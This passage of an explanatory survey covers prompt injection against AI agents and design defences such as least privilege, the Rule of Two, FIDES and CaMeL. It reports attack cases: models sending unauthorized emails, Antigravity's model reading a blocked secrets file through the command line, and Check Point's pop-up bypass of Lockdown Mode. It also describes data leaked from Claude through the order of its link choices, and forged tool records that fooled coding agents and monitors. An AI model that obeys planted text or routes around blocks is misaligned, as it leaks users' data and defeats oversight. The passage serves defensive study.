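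Stating limits clearly also prevents some failures. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 100 email threads in which a colleague made two requests: one that the user had authorized, and one to write to an outsider, which the user had not authorized. GPT-5.4 sent the unauthorized message in 34% of threads and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user had said that outside messages needed approval, the rates fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and 12% for GPT-5.2.

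A system can sometimes reject a claim without deciding whether it is true. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, studied agents that choose between software packages. In their attack, a publisher's description of its own package falsely states that a rival package is no longer maintained. Labelling each description with its publisher's name did not stop the attack in any of 72 cases. They then used a language model to identify what each claim was about, and software to check whether the publisher was entitled to make it, under the rule that a publisher may describe its own package but not a rival's. Removing sentences that failed the check stopped 130 of the 131 attacks that had succeeded without it, and changed none of 348 honest choices.

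In the refund example, this rule lets the employee state what the trip cost but not that the department head approved it. The software would ignore a claim of approval, even a true one, and look for the approval at its source. But the rule would not catch an employee who lied about the cost.

### Prompt injection or deception

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a type of social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving access or information. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that detecting a well-developed attack is as hard as detecting a lie. But four versions of the refund case show that attacks can look alike to a detector and still exploit different mistakes.

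| What happens | The assistant's mistake | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| An email orders a payment and the assistant obeys | It treats data as an instruction | Separating instructions from data |
| The body of an email imitates a second email from the department head | It mistakes the sender's text for a record of who wrote what | Keeping trusted records apart from untrusted text |
| An employee falsely claims to have approval | It accepts an approval from someone who cannot give it | Checking the approval at its source |
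| The department head approves a trip that never took place | It believes a false statement from the right person | Checking receipts |

The imitation email is an example of agent data injection, a term used by Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. The assistant continues with the user's task but relies on forged details, such as a false sender name. Leading agent defences separated instructions from data but did not distinguish trusted data from untrusted data. Ordinary injected instructions succeeded against them in at most 0.7% of cases, while forged data succeeded in up to 50%.

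If prompt injection means that text gains authority its source does not have, the first three cases qualify and the last is ordinary deception. Louck and colleagues reserve the term for text that contains instructions, which would exclude the employee's false claim. The broader definition seems more useful for security because, in each of the first three cases, the company can identify whose authority the attacker used and check with that person or a reliable record.

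Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments with messages forged to look like the user's therefore involve prompt injection, and much of it is preventable. Their proof also covers deception. It does not depend on anything specific to language models, so a human clerk with the same email and no way to check it would face the same choice. Companies have long had this problem with their staff. In OpenAI's example, some customers will inevitably mislead a customer service worker who can issue refunds, so the employer uses separate software to limit how much the worker can pay out.

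## Limiting what a manipulated assistant can reach and do

If some planted text will always get through, developers have to design the software around an AI assistant so that the model can do little harm by following that text. The methods range from removing tools the assistant doesn't need to tracking the origin of every value it handles. Stricter methods stop more attacks, but they usually block more legitimate work too.

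### Narrow tools and credentials

Least privilege means giving a component only the access its current task needs. When the head of personnel asks the example company's assistant to summarize the morning's email, the assistant needs to read one day's messages. It doesn't need to read the salary list, send mail, or load images from outside servers. If the software withholds these abilities until the summary is finished, planted text cannot make the assistant send out salaries, however persuasive it is. Permission checks before retrieval would not prevent that theft on their own.

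Developers can also make tools safer by narrowing what they can do. For example, a tool might send email only to the company's own addresses, or a login key might allow the assistant to read data but not change it. Willison recommends that any login keys a coding agent can see belong to test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief gains little by stealing them.

A restriction has to cover every route to the data it protects. By default, Google's coding tool Antigravity does not open files that a project keeps out of its shared code, which often contain passwords. In a November 2025 demonstration by the security company PromptArmor, text planted on a web page led the model to look for such a file. The file-reading tools blocked access, so the model read the file through the command line.

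In their experiments with forged data, Choi and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 49.1% to 22.2%, and the agent completed 81.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without Progent. Progent stopped attacks only where a rule covered the value the attacker forged.

### Human confirmation

If a task needs a risky tool, the software can hold each call until the user approves it. The head of personnel would presumably refuse to send the salary list to a supplier. But Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) that tired or overloaded reviewers approve unsafe actions. Suppose an assistant asks for approval 100 times a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious. The user would see an attack about once every 100 days, after approving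 thousands of harmless requests.

Approval also fails if the user sees a false account of the action. Choi and colleagues planted text in the description of a proposed code change that imitated the record of an earlier tool call. Three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, mistook the harmless change in this forged record for the one they had to review. All three asked the user before merging the real, malicious change, but the reasoning they displayed made it look safe. The user could have found the problem by opening the change separately, but the agent was meant to save them that work.

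A second model that monitors the agent may not help the reviewer. In the same study, one such monitor referred 14 of 108 attacks to a human but gave the correct reason for only one of those 14.

Developers also have to decide which actions need approval, and an action that looks harmless may not be. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email to the user's own inbox without approval. In May 2026 Willison described an attack in which such an email contained external images. When the user opened it, loading the images could send download links for the user's files to the attacker.

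User confirmation works best when requests are rare and the software shows the recipient and the data from its own records, not from the model's explanation.

### The Rule of Two

In October 2025 Meta proposed the Rule of Two, under which an unsupervised agent should have at most two of these three properties within one session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, through human approval or another reliable check. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers damage other than data theft, such as deleting files.

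The example assistant has all three properties. The company could split it into two assistants, one that answers questions from personnel files and never reads outside email, and another that reads outside email but cannot open the files. Neither could carry out the salary theft alone. The split would fail if the two shared a memory, because text planted through the email assistant could reach the one with access to the files in a later session.

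An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm, for example by publishing a phishing link on the company's website.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees while they depend on current language models. They propose six designs that restrict what an agent can do, based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

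| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | The choice of action, if the attacker is the user |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | The content those calls handle, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own document |
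| Dual model | A model with tools never reads outside text, and a model without tools reads it | The values that the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and other models | The values that the program handles |
| Context minimization | The software removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | The step that comes before the removal |

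Map-reduce would suit a request to find this month's invoices and forward them to the accounts department. A model reads each file separately and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can cause a false "yes" and be forwarded, but an attacker could also get a file forwarded by sending a real invoice. The malicious file cannot affect the other files or change the recipient.

### The dual-model pattern

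Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023. A privileged model, called the planner here, receives the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined model, the reader, processes untrusted text and has no tools. If the reader returned free text to the planner, it could pass on an injected instruction, so ordinary software stores the reader's answer in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can then specify `$VAR1` as an email's recipient without seeing the address, which the software fills in when it calls the email tool.

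This stops planted text from choosing the tools, but the text can still determine what goes into the variable. If the reader has to find a supplier's address in an email, an attacker can put a false one in the email, and the planner will send the message there without any change to the user's plan.

### Information-flow control and FIDES

Information-flow control labels data by source and secrecy, and blocks actions that would move it in ways those labels don't permit. Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), gives each piece of data a trust label, which records whether an untrusted source could have influenced it, and a secrecy label, which lists the people who may read it.

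Data made from several sources takes the stricter label of each kind. It counts as trusted only if all its sources are trusted, and if R(x) and R(y) are the sets of people who may read x and y, then

R(x combined with y) = R(x) ∩ R(y).

Only people who may read both sources may read the result, as with the earlier summary of the salary list and the staff handbook.

Before each tool call, the software applies two rules:

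- An action with consequences may go ahead only if everything that led to it is trusted.
- Data x may go out through a channel only if every person who can read the channel belongs to R(x).

The secrecy rule would stop the salary list from reaching the supplier even if the model had followed the planted text, but it would not stop the assistant from deleting a calendar entry on that text's instructions. The trust rule is meant to prevent such deletions.

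These rules prevent an ordinary agent from completing many tasks, because one email from a stranger makes its whole context untrusted. Costa and colleagues found that applying them to a basic GPT-4o agent in the AgentDojo benchmark reduced its completion rate from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20.0% on Slack tasks.

FIDES avoids some of this loss by keeping the planner's context trusted. When a tool returns untrusted text, the software puts it in a variable, while trusted parts of the same result, such as a date, stay visible to the planner. This also allows more precise rules, such as a policy that requires a trusted recipient for a message but accepts an untrusted body.

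Sometimes the planner needs information about the hidden text before it can continue. Suppose the user asks the assistant to check three emails and add any requested meeting to the calendar. The planner has the reader check for a request and return only "yes" or "no". A malicious email can cause a false "yes", but one bit is too little to carry an instruction. If the answer is "yes", the reader extracts the date and names into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it.

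### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) combines the dual-model pattern with labels and has the planner write its whole plan as a program. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The planner works from the user's request alone and writes in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a short policy written for that tool, which allows or refuses the call.

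Suppose the head of personnel asks the assistant to find the accounts contact in the supplier's latest email and send that person a purchase order. The email contains a planted instruction to send the salary list to a stranger, and it also gives the stranger's address as the accounts contact. The planner might write this program:

```
mail    = get_latest_email("supplier")
contact = ask_reader("Find the accounts contact's address", mail)
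order   = get_file("purchase order")
send_email(contact, order)
```

1. The planner writes all four lines before any tool runs. It never reads the email, so the email cannot add a line that opens the salary list.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and stores it in `mail`, labelled as coming from the supplier.
3. The reader receives the email and the question. The planted instruction may influence it, but it has no tools and has to return an email address. It returns the stranger's, and the interpreter labels `contact` as derived from the supplier's email.
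4. The interpreter fetches the purchase order and labels it with the people who may read it. The stranger is not among them.
5. Before the last line runs, the policy for sending email examines both values. The address comes from an untrusted source, and its owner may not read the order, so the interpreter refuses the call.

The instruction to steal the salary list had no effect because no line of the program opens that file. The dual-model pattern would also have made that instruction ineffective, without using labels. Only the label check stopped the purchase order from going to the stranger.

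A policy that requires a trusted recipient would also block a genuine address that appeared only in the email. The head of personnel could avoid this by typing the address in her request, because CaMeL treats values from the user as trusted.

### Attack success, tasks completed and cost

Three systems from 2026 change the design. *CaMeLoT* checks the whole program before any tool runs. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) extends the protection to data that the assistant saves for later requests. Randori, an agent that Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) built for *The LLMbda Calculus*, runs in a new programming language designed to track labels.

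The table shows results on AgentDojo for FIDES, CaMeL and two of the successors, with and without the label checks. The last column gives the attack success rate as a share of attacked runs. The FIDES figures are simple averages over AgentDojo's four environments, and the CaMeL figures come from Garby and colleagues' reruns.

| System and test | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, with checks | Attack success rate, with checks |
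|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 61% | 50% | 0% |
| CaMeL, banking only, GPT-5.2 | 67% | 38% | 0% |
| CaMeL, banking only, MiMo-v2.5 | 71% | 38% | 0% |
| Randori, banking only, GPT-5.2 | – | 75% | 0.5% |
| SPA, single requests | 53% | 29% | 0% |
| SPA, series of requests | 63% | 35% | 0.2% |

The tests use different models and tasks, so the rows cannot be used to rank the systems. The banking figures are also imprecise because each system tried only 16 tasks, three times each.

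The zeros are stronger evidence than the near-zero rates that detectors achieve against fixed attacks, because these systems' defences do not depend on how a text is worded. An attacker who rewrites an email 800 times still cannot add a line to CaMeL's program or remove a label. But the zeros hold only if the labels are right, and Costa and colleagues gave FIDES favourable ones. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, whereas a company would not have a list of future attacks. AgentDojo also counted three successful attacks against FIDES with the checks on, but the researchers dismissed them after reading the cases.

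Garby and colleagues found that 97 of the 144 banking combinations needed a tool call or file that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so fixing the plan in advance was usually enough to stop the attack. Choi and colleagues' forged data was harder to stop. On GPT-5.2, it succeeded in 25.0% of attacks on CaMeL without its policies, about half the rate for the undefended agent. The strictest form of label tracking stopped all of the attacks, but CaMeL then completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks.

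Tasks fail under these defenses for two reasons. Some require an action based on untrusted data, which the rules forbid. Others fail because the planner writes a program that doesn't do what the user wanted. Nikolaou and colleagues ran AgentDojo's 97 tasks without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL completed 49 and *CaMeLoT* completed 51, while 22 failed under both because the plan was wrong. Better models should reduce these planning failures. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES without checks completed only 6.3% fewer tasks than a basic agent.

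Part of the problem is that the planner has to write code for results it has not received. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to teams of agents, found that developers had to add a description of each tool's output format before the agents could complete a reasonable number of tasks. Developers only need to do this once for each set of tools.

Randori's better result comes partly from relaxing the rules. Its planner may endorse a value, which means declaring in advance that the program can use it despite its untrusted source. Without endorsement, the share of tasks completed fell from 75% to 62.5% on Qwen3.7-plus. Two attacks succeeded in 1,296 attacked runs on three models, and both used an endorsed value.

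These systems also take more computing. In FIDES, each question to the reader adds a model call, which uses time and tokens. Randori runs its program on artificial data before running it on the real account. *CaMeLoT* avoids some of this computing by rejecting a bad plan before any tool has run. It can also enforce rules about the order of events, such as requiring approval before an agent disconnects a computer.

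SPA addresses a risk that arises across requests, which single-request tests do not detect. Girrens and Wang describe a user who asks the assistant for details of an invoice on Monday and asks it to pay the invoice on Tuesday. If the planner rereads the stored invoice on Tuesday, any text planted in the invoice can influence the new plan. SPA therefore gives the planner only a description of what it has stored, and fetches the invoice with its original label when the program runs. With the checks on, SPA retrieved the stored item that a later request needed in 89.9% of cases. The trust rule would still block a payment to an account number taken from the invoice.

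### What the guarantees exclude

None of these systems guarantees that an answer is true. The supplier's email can make the reader return a false summary, and the interpreter will deliver it as planned. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that produces an empty summary. A company can also require that the content of messages come from trusted data, but then the assistant could not send anyone a summary of outside email.

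Information can also escape through an agent's choices. FIDES guarantees only what Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy, which covers data that moves directly from one place to another. If the assistant contacts one website when a salary is above $60,000 and a different one when it is below, the owner of either site learns something about the salary, even though no request contains it. The timing of requests can also reveal information. Costa and colleagues exclude these leaks because a rule strict enough to prevent them would forbid most useful actions once the agent had read anything secret.

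CaMeL tries to track choices too, but Garby and colleagues found a gap in its tracking. For example, a program might set a public variable to "rich" and change it to "poor" only if a secret bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the line that makes the change never runs, so the interpreter never labels the variable as secret. The program can then send an email whenever the variable is "rich", revealing that the balance is high. An outside attacker would find this hard to exploit, because the planner writes the program without reading the attacker's text.

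Garby and colleagues therefore defined their language formally and gave a computer-checked proof that secret data in a program cannot affect the probabilities of what an outsider observes, apart from whether the program finishes. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) had also recommended a dedicated language, because features that CaMeL takes from Python make strong guarantees difficult.

Even a correct interpreter will enforce policies and labels that are wrong. CaMeL needs a policy for every sensitive tool, and Girrens and Wang point out that its security depends on every policy being correct and complete. Labelling mistakes can also weaken its security. With CaMeL's normal policies switched on, 23.1% of Choi and colleagues' forged-data attacks still succeeded, only slightly fewer than the 25.0% that succeeded without policies. They traced this to a bug that dropped the untrusted label when the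 reader extracted a value.

The most serious limit is that some tasks, such as the onboarding checklist, require actions that depend on what a document says, which the rules exist to prevent. Costa and colleagues found that the right tool calls depended on the data in 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks but in about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks.

In one banking task, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In Garby and colleagues' tests of CaMeL without policies, the planner solved this by writing a program that could carry out any tool call specified in the file, which let an attacker take control through the file. Both successful attacks on Randori involved a similar task, in which the user asked the agent to make the payment specified in a file that the attacker had replaced. Labels can block such payments altogether, but they can't show which file is genuine,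 which is the same dilemma that unverifiable claims create.

### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

Companies can limit outgoing traffic without redesigning the agent. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional ChatGPT setting that restricts connections to the web and outside services to make data theft by prompt injection less likely. Privacy Guides reported OpenAI's announcement of the setting in *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (February 2026), and OpenAI began a wider release in June.

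ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode turns off agent mode, deep research, images in replies, file downloads and network access for code written in the Canvas editor. ChatGPT can still read web pages, but only from stored copies, so a request for a page does not reach the page owner's server. The stored copies can still contain planted text, and, as The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* points out, the setting cannot stop injections. A user might therefore still get a manipulated answer.

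*Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how the security company Check Point got around Lockdown Mode. ChatGPT can preview a web page that appears in a reply, and it runs the preview in a sandbox that stops the page from contacting outside servers without the user's consent. ChatGPT intercepted direct attempts to open a new window, but the sandbox's settings still allowed pop-ups. A page could embed another frame and use it to open a pop-up that was free of the sandbox's restrictions. An attacker could use this to send out the user's chats, and in the desktop application the attack required no clicks. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September.

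The mistake was in the implementation. Blocking outgoing requests would have protected the chats, whatever the model did, if the block had covered pop-ups. But the case also shows how hard the principle is to apply, because an outgoing channel can lie in a feature unrelated to the model. OpenAI had missed one before. In March 2026, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) had reported a path to the internet from the supposedly isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code.

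### Claude's limits on web addresses

Anthropic kept live web access in Claude but restricted the addresses that the fetching tool could visit. In the chat app, the tool could open an address if the user had typed it, a web search had returned it, or it appeared on a page the tool had already fetched, but not if Claude had composed it. If planted text told Claude to add private data to the end of an address, the software therefore refused the request.

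In July 2026, Willison described how the researcher Ayush Paul extracted a user's data from Claude without Claude composing any web address. Paul built a website with a page for each letter of the alphabet, each linking to further pages. Text on the site persuaded Claude to spell out the user's name by following the links one letter at a time. Paul had written every address in advance, but the order in which Claude visited them revealed the name. He also obtained the user's home city and employer. The site showed the planted text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made it harder for others to notice.

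Choosing one of n links conveys up to log₂ n bits, so each choice among 26 letters conveys up to about 4.7 bits. Stealing a long document this way is slow, but the rate is enough for a name, a short password or a salary.

This flaw was in the rule itself, unlike the Lockdown Mode flaw. The software enforced the rule correctly, but the rule was based only on who had written an address, not on what the choice between addresses would reveal. This is a practical example of a leak through choices, which the FIDES guarantee does not cover.

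Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it stopped the tool from following links on pages it had fetched. This makes Claude less useful for browsing a website. Claude can still choose among search results, so an attacker with several pages in the results could in principle learn a little from which one Claude opens, though much less than from the links it followed.

Developers who use the fetching tool through Anthropic's API have a further option, which is to list the sites it may visit. Willison calls it tricky to find sites that nobody can use to carry data out, and several products have had trouble with such lists:

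| Product | What the list allowed | How data could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Agentforce | A domain whose registration had expired | The researchers registered the domain themselves |
| Google Antigravity | A service for recording web requests | Anyone could open an account and read the requests sent to it |
| Superhuman, an email program | Google's document site | A request for an image could submit data to the attacker's Google form |
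| Claude Cowork | Anthropic's own API | The agent uploaded files with the attacker's login key |

Apart from the expired domain, these services worked as their owners intended, but as with the approved servers in EchoLeak, knowing who owned them was not enough to keep data safe. Anyone can create a Google form, so a company that applies the secrecy rule consistently has to treat Google's document site as a public channel and keep private data out of every request to it.
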